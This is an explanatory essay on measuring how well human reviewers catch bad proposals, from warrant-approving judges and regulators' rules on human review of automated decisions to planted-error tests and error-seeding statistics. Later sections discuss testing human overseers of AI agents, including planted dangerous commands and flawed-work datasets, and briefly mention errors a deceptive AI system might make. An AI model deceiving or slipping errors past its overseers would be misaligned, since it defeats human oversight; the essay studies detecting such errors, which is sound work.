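The judiciary's statement, as reported, doesn't specify the inaccuracies. The software may have recorded some reviews as shorter than they were, since some judges told the researchers that it had thrown them out halfway through and that they feared the clock had restarted. The researchers found no sign of this, but they concede that restarted clocks probably wouldn't show in their data. Recorded times can also be too long, because they include anything else the judge did while the application was open.

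The differences between judges are harder to explain away. Within a single judicial district, some judges approved nearly everything and others less than 80%. From that gap we can work out a minimum number of mistakes, even without knowing how many applications are bad. A judge who never erred would reject exactly the share of applications that are bad, and each percentage point above or below that share requires at least one mistake per 100 applications. So if one judge rejects 1% and another rejects 20% of the same kind of applications, they must together make at least 19 mistakes for every 100 applications each reviews, though we can't tell from the rejection rates alone which judge is making them.

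The base rate for the bound can also come from colleagues' decisions. De Figueiredo et al. note that most judges found at least 4% to 5% of applications unworthy of approval. If 4% of applications should in fact have been denied, a judge who denied 1 in 200 from the same stream caught at most an eighth of the bad ones.

Both calculations assume that the judges saw similar applications, which is doubtful. Court administrators told the researchers that the assignment of judges is far from random, and several officers said they often held back an application until a more favourable judge came on shift. If officers did this mostly with weak applications, the strict judges saw stronger applications than the lenient ones did, and the real gap in strictness is wider than it appears.

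But the researchers' method of identifying judges could make the gap look wider than it is. Each approved warrant carries the judge's name, but no such record survives for denials. In an appendix, de Figueiredo and colleagues explain that they worked out the shifts from the approved warrants and credited every denial in a shift to the judge who had approved most of the warrants in it. Suppose the judge on call handles 60 of a shift's 100 applications, a backup handles the other 40, and each denies 6%. The method gives all six denials to the judge on call, who then seems to deny 9.6%, while the backup seems to approve everything. The researchers left out two of the eight districts, where backups stepped in too often to tell the judges apart, and they admit that the method is imperfect elsewhere. It probably can't explain all of a 20-point gap, but it could explain some of it.

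De Figueiredo and colleagues read the differences between judges as evidence that the average judge is not rubber-stamping. This doesn't follow if rubber-stamping means approving regardless of quality, because judges who denied applications at random, each at a different rate, would also differ. The researchers consider random denial implausible, which is fair, since a denial takes more work than an approval. But the differences show only that the outcome depends on the judge. Former prosecutors were less likely to approve than other judges, and judges with law degrees were less likely to approve than those without. The researchers say they have no true measure of the applications' quality, so they can't tell whether the strict judges were denying bad applications or good ones.

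### Reading the approved warrants again

The direct way to learn about quality is to have someone else properly review a random sample of approvals. This estimates the share of approvals that were bad, which a rejection rate doesn't show.

Suppose a reviewer rejects 6% of proposals, and careful re-readers judge 5% of a random sample of her approvals to be bad. Of every 100 proposals, she approved 94, and about 4.7 of those were bad. She caught at most 6 bad proposals, so her catch rate is at most 6 out of 10.7, or 56%. If the re-readers had found 1% of the approvals to be bad, the upper limit would be 86%, and at 10% it would be 39%. These are upper limits because some of her six refusals may have been mistakes. Re-reading a sample of the refusals would show roughly how many were, and so allow estimates of the base rate, the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. Utah cannot do this because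 it has thrown the refusals away.

De Figueiredo and colleagues re-read 231 randomly chosen approvals. They report that most were justified and a few were not, as they had expected. In one case, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and obtained a warrant to take DNA from two suspects, but the affidavit gave no clear reason why DNA would help. In another, an officer had good evidence that somebody was sharing child abuse material from an internet address, and the judge allowed a search of everyone who lived in the house. Warrants with missing addresses or garbled wording were more common, though nearly all of those met the legal standard.

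The researchers say that "several" of the 231 warrants were bad but don't give a number, so nobody can calculate a ceiling from their report. Even a count would leave some uncertainty at this sample size. For example, five bad warrants out of 231 would be 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 5%.

The researchers also read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions. These applications were about as long as the rest. One used nearly 2,700 words to request a night-time raid without knocking, and the judge approved it in 46 seconds. In another, the officer had typed "a rose gold iPhone" in the field for the place to search. The judge approved it in 39 seconds, and the warrant named no owner or address, so on its face it covered anybody's rose gold iPhone. The researchers think the slip was probably harmless,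 but a judge who had read the warrant would have seen it. The case shows that a careless approval happened, but 40 warrants chosen because they were approved quickly are little evidence of how often that happens.

The result of re-reading approved applications depends on the re-reader's standard, and judges disagree about how much certainty probable cause requires. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges gave answers from 10% to 90%, with an average of about 45%. In a 2016 survey of 124 judges, the average was about 50%, and the answers still varied widely. Two honest re-readers could therefore report very different shares of bad approvals from the same sample. A better design would have several people grade each application separately, without knowing what the judge decided, and would mix refusals in with the approvals.

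Search results are another possible way to judge approvals. Police report what each search found, and the researchers plan to study how often warrants turn up what the officers were looking for. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that its warrant was bad, since if the standard is 45% certainty, more than half of the searches that just meet it can fail. But if one judge's warrants found evidence much less often than a colleague's in similar cases, that would suggest she was approving weaker applications. Judges rarely learn these results, and later courts seldom correct their decisions. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants got physical evidence thrown out in 0.69% of them.

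A re-reader who has only the application will also miss anything the judge could not have seen. De Figueiredo and colleagues report that the officers behind the 2020 raid in Louisville that killed Breonna Taylor had lied under oath to get the warrant. Rereading the affidavit could not reveal such a lie. The Inspector General's auditors found the FBI's errors because they compared the applications with the case files.

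The researchers recommend that courts do some of this routinely. A second judge could review all of a colleague's decisions from a randomly chosen hour, or judges could review some of their past decisions with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The researchers prefer this to a compulsory minimum reading time, which would keep officers waiting without ensuring that judges read.

### When the proposals get worse

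The last kind of evidence is how the rejection rate responds when the base rate changes. If the base rate rises and the reviewer behaves as before, the rejection rate rises by (c − f) times the increase, because r = f + b(c − f). A rubber stamp's rejection rate would not change. If the share of bad proposals rises from 2% to 12% and rejections rise from 3% to 10%, counterfactual sensitivity (c − f) is 7/10, or 0.7.

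This only works if we know from another source how much worse the proposals became, the reviewer did not change at the same time, and the proposers are slow to adapt. Priest and Klein claimed that, because of selection, the share of trials that plaintiffs win won't vary with the legal standard, and many researchers concluded that win rates can't reveal a change in the law. By the same reasoning, if a judge became stricter, officers would soon withhold more applications and her rejection rate would drift back to where it was. Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, reply that selection is only partial, so win rates still carry some information. In Gelbach's (2016) model, the probability that a case goes to court depends on the parties' beliefs, so a change that alters those beliefs can also alter which cases are tried. A sudden change is therefore more informative than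 a slow one, because we can see its effect before the proposers adjust.

American federal grand juries recently changed in this way. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that must agree before federal prosecutors can charge somebody with a serious crime. It hears the prosecutors' evidence without a defence lawyer present and decides whether there is probable cause. For decades these panels almost never refused to indict, and critics called them rubber stamps too. In 2025, grand juries in Washington and some other cities refused repeatedly, often in cases that grew out of protests or the deployment of federal agents.

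The reading most favourable to grand juries is that prosecutors used to drop weak cases themselves and then stopped. If so, the earlier approval rate reflected strong cases, and the refusals show that jurors could recognise weak ones all along.

The jurors may have changed instead. Grand jurors come from the local population, and people who resented the deployments might have refused to indict even when the evidence was sound. Others may have accepted the evidence but thought a serious charge was too harsh for what the person had done. Both would be false rejections by the legal standard, and they would raise the rejection rate without making the panel better at stopping weak cases.

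It would help to check whether the same grand juries kept indicting people in ordinary cases. If they did, they were at least distinguishing between cases, though possibly on the basis of politics rather than evidence. To find out which, experienced prosecutors from elsewhere could grade the evidence in each case without knowing the outcome. Outsiders can rarely do this because grand jury proceedings are secret.

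## What do override rates and review times show when people sign off a computer's decisions?

Records of people checking computers should be easier to interpret than records of judges reviewing police applications. A police officer learns which applications a judge will refuse and stops sending them. A program that scores job applicants or flags suspected fraud normally doesn't adapt like this, so its bad recommendations reach the reviewer along with its good ones. Software can also log every recommendation, when the reviewer opened it and whether she changed it.

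The *override rate* is the share of a computer's recommendations that the human reviewer changes or refuses. It depends on how often the computer is wrong as well as on the reviewer. Companies and regulators care about override rates because the legal rules that apply can depend on whether a person or a computer made the decision.

### When a signature doesn't count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that there are three exceptions, for contracts, legal obligations and consent. Britain inherited the GDPR, and its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns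 in its guidance on AI that a human rubber stamp does not take a decision outside Article 22. Under that guidance, an organisation can't avoid the rule just by having an employee click "confirm" on whatever the computer recommends.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated people's credit scores, but banks decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. A low score led to a refusal almost every time, and the court thus treated near-total agreement between score and outcome as a sign of who had really decided. But the agreement shows only that the banks relied on the scores, and they might still have caught one that was obviously wrong.

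The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations used to need an exception to take such decisions, but the Act lets them take most of them if they offer safeguards. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it.

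The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026) sets out what makes human review meaningful. The reviewer should assess every decision before it takes effect, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. Occasional spot checks are not enough. A reviewer who meets all these conditions can catch errors but may still miss most of them.

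The guidance is not yet final. The consultation has closed, and the ICO's *Technology* page gave the publication date as "Winter 2026". On 13 November 2026, the ICO's online advertising report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its products on automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions under regulations that took effect in May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

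Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, Article 14 of its AI Act will require companies that build these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what a system can't do, watch for *automation bias* (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking), disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

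### Clerks, doctors and drivers

In the 2010s, job centres in Poland used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kind of help they could get. Clerks could change the result but rarely did. This could mean that the program was making the decisions, as critics concluded, since a busy clerk has little reason to disagree with the computer if agreeing takes no effort. It could also mean that the program sorted most people correctly. Poland's constitutional court later struck down the scheme because of how the government had made its rules, so the ruling didn't settle whether the clerks were rubber-stamping.

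Patients have accused Cigna, an American health insurer, of having its doctors sign off on rejected claims in batches, spending only seconds on each, after software had picked out the claims to reject. Cigna disputes this. If the accusation is true, the doctors can't have read the patients' medical records, so their signatures gave no protection against mistakes that only the records would reveal. Most of the rejections could still have been right, because the software may have correctly matched treatments against a list of what the insurer covers.

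In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whom Uber had dismissed after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the flags. The court found, without needing an override rate, that this review was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what its reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

In a separate case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million in August 2026. It found that Uber had suspended drivers its systems had flagged for suspected fraud, and deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, without human involvement, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). The case began with a complaint by 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed. It says it stopped the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with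 $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026).

Uber also denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*. It argues that the fine is disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count doesn't show who made the decisions. To interpret it, one would need to know how many drivers the software flagged. If the software had flagged 130, staff would have refused about 3% of its recommendations, and if it had flagged 500, they would have refused about three-quarters.

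### What the ICO asks organisations to record

The *Human review* section of the ICO's audit checklist for AI systems asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, and why. They should also write a test plan that covers the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerable error. Reviewers need training, independence and a manageable caseload. The list does not ask organisations to log how long each review takes.

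According to its AI guidance, the ICO may class decisions as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. This seems reasonable, because routine agreement alone doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, but an organisation whose reviewers always agree should be able to produce other evidence that they assess the output.

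The logging rules could discourage overrides if a reviewer must write down her reasons for changing a recommendation but can accept it with one click. One possible fix comes from the ICO's AI guidance, which says reviewers should learn to explain their acceptances as well as their rejections. Explaining every acceptance would take a lot of time, but an organisation could ask for reasons on a random sample.

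The checklist's most interesting item, "mystery shopping", is only an option to consider. The organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This wording is confusing because, read literally, it describes a test of whether a reviewer who is right will back down. The ICO probably also means to test whether reviewers disagree in the first place, which would be a planted-error test. Either version would give better evidence than anything on the compulsory list, because the organisation would know which answer was right.

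ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. Most of them believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence it saw indicated they were making solely automated decisions. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to distrust what organisations say about their own checking.

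An organisation that wrongly claims meaningful human involvement also avoids challenges to its decisions that might show its reviewers are missing errors. Under the UK's safeguards, people can demand a human review of a solely automated decision about them. The ICO tells organisations to analyse the results, because the system may be faulty if reviewers regularly change challenged decisions. But these safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start.

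### Too fast to have read it

A very short review can be strong evidence of rubber-stamping. Suppose a decision depends on a 1,200-word file, which takes an adult five minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A reviewer who approves the computer's recommendation after ten seconds has time to read about 40 words. If she does this every time, her approvals can't depend on the rest of the file.

A reviewer who spent only ten seconds on a decision, according to the log, may still have considered it properly. She might have read the file earlier, perhaps on paper. She might have needed to check only one field, such as whether a licence had expired. If she signs decisions in batches, the software may have recorded only the time she took to sign. A record of whether she opened the file would settle some of these doubts.

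Long reviews are much weaker evidence, because a file can stay open through lunch, as the recorded times of Utah's judges showed.

Organisations that don't log review times can still estimate the maximum average time per decision from the caseload. A reviewer who signs 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has an average of 58 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If a file takes five minutes to read, she can't be reading most of them, however well trained she is. An employer can do this calculation before hiring anyone, which makes the ICO's advice on caseloads more useful than it looks.

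Averages can hide decisions that get almost no review. The ICO gives the example of a hiring manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager looks carefully at the green ones but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, and the ICO classes those rejections as solely automated. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and five seconds on each of 80 red ones. The average is just over two minutes per candidate, which sounds respectable. If he turns down 4 of the green candidates and accepts every red score, his overall override rate is 4%, which could also look respectable, but any good candidate whom the software marked red has been rejected.

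Both measures should therefore be calculated separately for each kind of recommendation, particularly the kind that does the most harm when it is wrong.

### Agreement with an accurate computer

A low override rate means little unless we know how often the computer is wrong. Suppose a reviewer signs 400 recommendations in a row without changing one. If the computer is wrong 5% of the time, someone who catches half of its errors would have about a 1 in 25,000 chance of such a run, so this reviewer is almost certainly catching fewer than half. If the computer is wrong once in 1,000 cases, someone who catches half of its errors would have an 82% chance of the same run.

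To find the computer's error rate, an organisation can have experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the computer's answer, since automation bias could affect them too. An organisation that follows the ICO's checklist should already have an override log and a test of the system's accuracy, and can combine the two. If 8% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 2%, they catch at most a quarter of the errors.

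Software faults offer better evidence, and companies probably discard most of it. When engineers find a bug, they can often list every case it affected. Suppose a bug gave 300 people the wrong score before anyone reported it, and reviewers had corrected 12 of those scores. The reviewers caught 4% of the errors. Engineers can identify the errors without relying on the reviewers' verdicts, and the reviewers didn't know they were being tested. The estimate may still be too high, since engineers are more likely to hear about bugs that reviewers notice. It also applies only to that kind of error.

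These records can reveal only a limited amount about errors that the reviewer couldn't see. The ICO's AI guidance suggests that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can use only the same data as the system. Yet in an example in its 2026 draft, the ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when an HR manager reviews data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee for lateness. If the clock was running ten minutes fast, the manager couldn't discover this from the data, however long he studied it, and would need to ask the employee.

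### What happens when overrides become a target

A manager worried about rubber-stamping might require reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations. A regulator could have a similar effect without setting a number, because organisations that expect routine agreement to attract attention have a reason to make sure their reviewers sometimes disagree.

Reviewers can meet such a target by overriding cases at random. Suppose a computer makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The table compares a reviewer who doesn't read the cases with one who does, before and after the 5% target is set.

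| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught, of 20 | Right answers overturned | Wrong decisions at the end | Counterfactual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Signs everything, then overrides 50 at random | 50 | 1 | 49 | 68 | 0 |
| Reads carefully | 20 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.74 |
| Reads carefully, then adds 30 doubtful cases | 50 | 17 | 33 | 36 | 0.82 |

The random reviewer's override rate now looks healthy, but she still catches errors only by chance and has more than tripled the number of wrong decisions.

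The target can also worsen the careful reviewer's results. She has already overridden every case she thought was wrong, so she has to add 30 that she merely found less convincing. She catches two more errors and overturns 28 right answers. Her counterfactual sensitivity still goes up, because it compares the share of wrong recommendations she overrides with the share of right ones, and there are 49 times as many right recommendations as wrong ones. The target improves her results only if letting a wrong recommendation through does more than 14 times as much harm as overturning a right one, and in that case she should already have been overriding more cases.

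Targets can also discourage overrides. An employer who wants quick decisions may treat each override as a delay, and reviewers will learn to avoid them. The ICO's AI guidance says reviewers must be confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system, and that this depends on the organisation's culture as well as its policies.

It is safer to judge reviewers on whether their overrides were right. An auditor who re-read the overrides would find that 49 of the random reviewer's 50 were mistakes, compared with 5 of the careful reviewer's original 20. The auditor would also have to check a sample of the recommendations that each reviewer accepted, because the reviewer who signs everything has no overrides to re-read.

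## How does a planted-error test work?

In a planted-error test, the tester puts known flaws into a few otherwise ordinary proposals, sends them to the reviewer with the rest of her work, and counts how many she rejects. The share she rejects is her catch rate for those flaws. The tester already knows these proposals are bad, whereas an auditor who re-reads finished decisions has to work out which proposals were bad and may overlook the same flaws as the reviewer.

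The Houston Forensic Science Center, a laboratory that examines evidence for the city's police, has run a programme of this kind since 2015. Its quality staff send the analysts fake cases mixed in with the real ones. The practical problems are much the same as in testing a judge or the user of an AI agent, although an analyst reports a finding, such as what is in a blood sample, rather than approving a proposal. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the staff solved these problems.

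### Choosing the flaws

The tester needs flaws that a competent reviewer could detect with the information she has and that should lead her to reject the request. For example, a warrant application might give two different house numbers. An officer's lie would work only if the reviewer has a record that contradicts it. Somebody other than the reviewer should confirm in advance that each flaw justifies a rejection. Otherwise the tester will mark down a reviewer who notices a trivial error and sensibly lets it pass.

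Mistakes from past proposals are probably the most realistic source of errors to plant. The Justice Department found that one of its surveillance applications lacked a required statement on an informant's reliability, and a tester could recreate that error by deleting the statement from a sound application. The tester could also pick lines at random and alter them, as Robert Tausworthe suggested for computer programs in 1977. This stops him from choosing only the flaws he finds interesting, but many random changes to a warrant application would be harmless, and he would have to discard those.

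Researchers who study AI oversight have published collections of flawed work with the errors marked. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets of 190 to almost 1,300 items each, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. The medical answers contain real mistakes that language models made on exam questions chosen to trip them up. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to a set of very hard science questions. For a set of problems about theorems, language models inserted the flaws, and people then checked them and rewrote some.

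Experts judged only 222 of the 319 medical items unambiguous enough to use. Without this check, testers would have scored reviewers against doubtful answers on nearly a third of the items. Recchia and colleagues concede that the errors they planted are somewhat artificial and may differ from those a deceptive AI system would make.

### Making the fakes look ordinary

The Houston staff studied real cases before making fake ones, to learn which items the police usually sent, how officers packed them and how they worded their requests. For a drink-driving case, the staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, take the supplier's label off the tubes and put the tubes in the kit that police officers use. They add a case number from the police's system, a name from a fake-name website and a driving licence number in the Texas format.

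Analysts still recognised 51 of the 901 fake cases they completed by the end of 2018. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write messily or with their non-dominant hand. Several blood kits arrived together with consecutive case numbers. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would hold it. One examiner thought that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never handled it before.

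Written proposals are easier to fake, because the tester can copy a real one and change a single passage. But an edit can leave traces, such as a new date that clashes with a later paragraph, and the reviewer may catch the clash instead of the planted flaw. The tester could also make harmless edits to some of the sound proposals, so that editing alone doesn't give a flawed one away.

### Why the test needs unaltered proposals

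If a test contained only flawed proposals, a reviewer who rejects everything would get the same perfect score as one who reads carefully. The tester can tell them apart by including sound proposals and measuring the share of these that each reviewer rejects, called the false-rejection rate, f. The reviewer who rejects everything then has a catch rate of 100%, a false-rejection rate of 100% and a counterfactual sensitivity of 0.

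People do score well by rejecting too much. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed a browser game in which players approve or deny an AI coding agent's commands. Of the players, 35.2% caught every dangerous command, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five of the safe ones. So about two in five of the players who caught every dangerous command also blocked many safe commands. The players knew they were being tested, and about a third of the commands were dangerous, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

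The Houston laboratory does the same with guns. An examiner compares two bullets or cartridge cases and decides whether they came from the same weapon. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report 386 test comparisons where the items came from the same gun and 143 where they came from different guns. An examiner who always answered "same gun" would be right on all 386 and wrong on all 143.

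Some of the unaltered proposals may also be bad. If 5% of ordinary proposals are bad, about 5% of the unaltered ones will be too, and the reviewer will be right to reject them. Suppose she rejects 40% of bad proposals and 1% of good ones. She will reject about 3% of the unaltered proposals, and the tester will put her false-rejection rate at 3% instead of 1%. This lowers her measured counterfactual sensitivity only slightly, from 39 points to 37, but a later calculation depends on the difference between 1% and 3%. To measure the false-rejection rate accurately, the tester needs proposals that experts have checked and found to be good.

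### Keeping the reviewer unaware, and stopping what she approves

People are more careful when they know somebody is testing them. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories received some samples openly marked as tests and others disguised as normal work. The laboratories missed more matches and reported more false ones on the disguised samples.

Reviewers can know that they are being tested. Houston's analysts know that some cases are fake, but not which ones. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who identifies a fake and can explain how they spotted it, and charges $1 for a wrong guess. Without a reward, analysts might spot tests and keep quiet, which would make the results look better than they should.

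The fewer people who know which cases are fake, the better. The Houston laboratory's quality division reports directly to senior management and is separate from the sections it tests. Since 2017 the record system has hidden the fake cases from everyone outside the division. Staff can submit a request in the name of a real, consenting police officer, then tell him about it so that he won't give the test away if an analyst phones with a question. The laboratory aims for fake cases equal to 5% of each section's monthly output, enough to accumulate evidence without burdening the analysts.

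Blinding creates a safety problem, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the test may approve the planted error. The tester has to intercept that approval before anyone acts on it. For example, if a judge signs a fake warrant for the wrong house, the tester has to stop the warrant before police search the house.

Planting an error can be simple in software. Anthropic, which makes the AI coding agent Claude Code, ran a test on 1,053 paid testers without telling them what it was measuring. During the session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. According to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由* (2026), only the displayed text changed, so a tester who clicked "approve" ran nothing harmful.

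Physical evidence takes more care. Houston's staff volunteer their own fingerprints for fake burglaries, and the police must not start looking for them. The laboratory therefore entered their prints in the local database under false names. It limits the fingerprint tests to property and other non-violent crimes because examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. An internal list keeps the DNA of staff and bought samples out of the national database, so the DNA tests can't show whether an analyst would carry out the national search correctly. A tester who wants to check the whole procedure should intercept the planted evidence as late as is safe.

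### Scoring and debriefing

The tester must know afterwards which item was which. Houston's crime lab marks bullets from different guns with ultraviolet ink that the examiner can't see. Twelve comparisons still had to be dropped from the analysis because staff hadn't marked the bullets or the ink had rubbed off.

The tester must also decide before the test what counts as a catch. Neuman and colleagues found no comparison in which an examiner wrongly matched two guns or wrongly ruled out a match. But in 106 of the 143 comparisons of items from different guns, the examiners answered "inconclusive". The laboratory accepts that answer when it is technically sound, and it deliberately included poor-quality items. If only a definite "different guns" counted as a catch, the examiners would have caught 26% of the different-gun comparisons. It can also be unclear whether to count a response such as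 a judge phoning the officer with a question or an editor asking for revisions. In most cases it is fair to count a response as a catch if it would have led the proposer to remove the flaw.

Reviewers can also reject a flawed proposal for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues therefore score the verdict and the naming of the actual error separately. Human programmers checking arguments about computer code named the right error about 60% of the time, although some of the failures may come from the difficulty of telling whether two descriptions refer to the same mistake. A rejection for the wrong reason still blocks the proposal at first, but the proposer will fix whatever the reviewer complained about and resubmit it with the real flaw still in it.

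In the debriefing, the tester tells reviewers which proposals were fakes and asks about the ones they missed or recognised. He should also listen for his own mistakes. One Houston analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine. The analyst was right because the quality staff had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

Hundl and colleagues class all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, which seems generous. In one of them, a supervisor and an analyst overlooked a ticked box for a fingerprint examination and did a drug analysis that made the examination impossible. Their drug result was correct, so the case counted as satisfactory. In response to the mistake, the laboratory now has a third person check for the tick.

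### Estimating the errors that nobody has found

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real errors a reviewer has missed. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, worked out how to do this for software in 1972. Gerald Weinberg had already suggested planting bugs to motivate programmers, an idea he took from radar stations, where occasional fake aircraft kept operators alert.

Mills adapted a method for counting animals, according to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force. To count the fish in a lake, biologists can catch some, tag them and put them back. If a fifth of the next catch has tags, the tagged fish are probably about a fifth of all the fish. Mills proposed adding marked individuals to the population, so the programmer plants known errors and a tester who can't tell them apart looks for errors of any kind. His estimate is:

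real errors in total = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

Suppose a programmer plants 20 errors, and a tester finds 15 of them along with 30 real ones. The tester found three-quarters of the planted errors. If she also found three-quarters of the real ones, there are 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 real errors, and 10 are still hidden.

The formula assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to find. If the planted ones are easier, it underestimates how many real errors remain. In the example, a tester who finds 75% of the planted errors but only 50% of the real ones has left 30 real errors in the program, but the formula still gives an estimate of 10.

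The Air Force report also describes a version that needs no planting, which was M. Hyman's idea. Two people check the same program separately and then compare lists. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 25, and 6 are on both lists. The second person found 6 of the first person's 20, or 30%. If she also found 30% of all the errors, her 25 imply a total of about 83, of which the two lists together contain only 39. Two judges could do this with the same pile of warrant applications. Small changes in the overlap change the estimate a lot. With 5 errors in common it would be 100, and with 4 it would be 125. The estimate will also be too low if some errors are easy for everybody and others hard for everybody, because the two people will find the same easy ones.

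When the tester has found every planted error, a second formula of Mills's, reproduced in a National Bureau of Standards guide to software testing, gives a level of confidence. Suppose she found all S planted errors and claims that the program has at most E real ones. If it had E + 1, she would have found them all and disproved her claim, unless a real error came last in the search. When all errors are equally easy to find, each of the S + E + 1 errors is equally likely to come last, so her level of confidence is the chance that a planted one does, S/(S + E + 1). A tester who finds all 99 planted errors and no real ones can be 99% confident that there are none. With only 9 planted errors, a claim of at most 10 real ones has a confidence of 45%.

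### From a rejection rate to the share of bad proposals

Mills's formula treats every error that the tester reports as a real one. A reviewer of proposals also rejects some good ones, so the calculation has to allow for her false-rejection rate. Her everyday rejection rate is r = f + b(c − f), and a planted-error test supplies the catch rate, c, and the false-rejection rate, f. We can then solve the equation for the base rate, b:

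b = (r − f) / (c − f)

Suppose a reviewer rejects 3% of proposals in her normal work, and in a test she catches 40% of the bad proposals and rejects 1% of the good ones. Then the share of bad proposals in her normal work is b = (3% − 1%) / (40% − 1%), or about 5%. Of every 100 proposals, about 5 are bad, and she rejects 2 of those and approves the other 3. She also rejects 1 good proposal.

Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator after a 1978 paper, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which a rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In an earlier study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and given a false positive in 3.1% of uninfected people.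 The formula lowers the estimate to 2.4%, because more than half of the positive results were probably false.

The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. Tests of reviewers can have the same problem. If bad proposals are rare, false rejections may make up much of the rejection rate, and a small error in f changes the answer a lot. Suppose the 1% in the example came from a reviewer rejecting one of 100 good proposals. The 95% confidence interval for f then runs from almost 0 to about 5%, so the share of bad proposals could be anywhere from 0 to 7.5%. With 10 rejections among 1,000 good proposals, the range for that share narrows to about 3% to 6%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two rates.

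The formula also fails when c equals f, as it does for a rubber stamp, because the denominator is then 0. If f is larger than r, the answer is usually negative. For example, if a reviewer rejects 4% of good proposals in a test but only 3% of all proposals at work, the formula would give −3% as the share of bad proposals. This could be bad luck in a small sample, or she may reject more readily in the test than at work. The calculation is valid only if the rates from the test also hold in everyday work, which requires the planted flaws to be about as hard to catch as the real ones.

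### How many planted errors are enough?

A reviewer who catches all 20 planted errors may still miss one bad proposal in seven. If her true miss rate were 14%, she would have about a 5% chance (0.86²⁰) of catching all 20. So the test rules out miss rates above 14% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

If a reviewer catches all n planted errors, the upper limit on her miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this formula for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warn against concluding that the drug is harmless. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives a shortcut for samples above 30, the "rule of three", which puts the limit at about 3/n. To show that her miss rate is below 5%, a reviewer has to catch 59 planted errors out of 59. To show that it is below 1%, she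 has to catch 299 out of 299, or 472 out of 473 if she misses one.

Few reviewers will ever see 299 planted errors. Someone who reviews 100 proposals a month, 5 of them with planted errors, would need about five years. The tester could give one planted error to each of 299 reviewers, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers, but that measures the group's average miss rate. If a tenth of the reviewers approve everything, the average will be at least 10%, but it won't show who they are.

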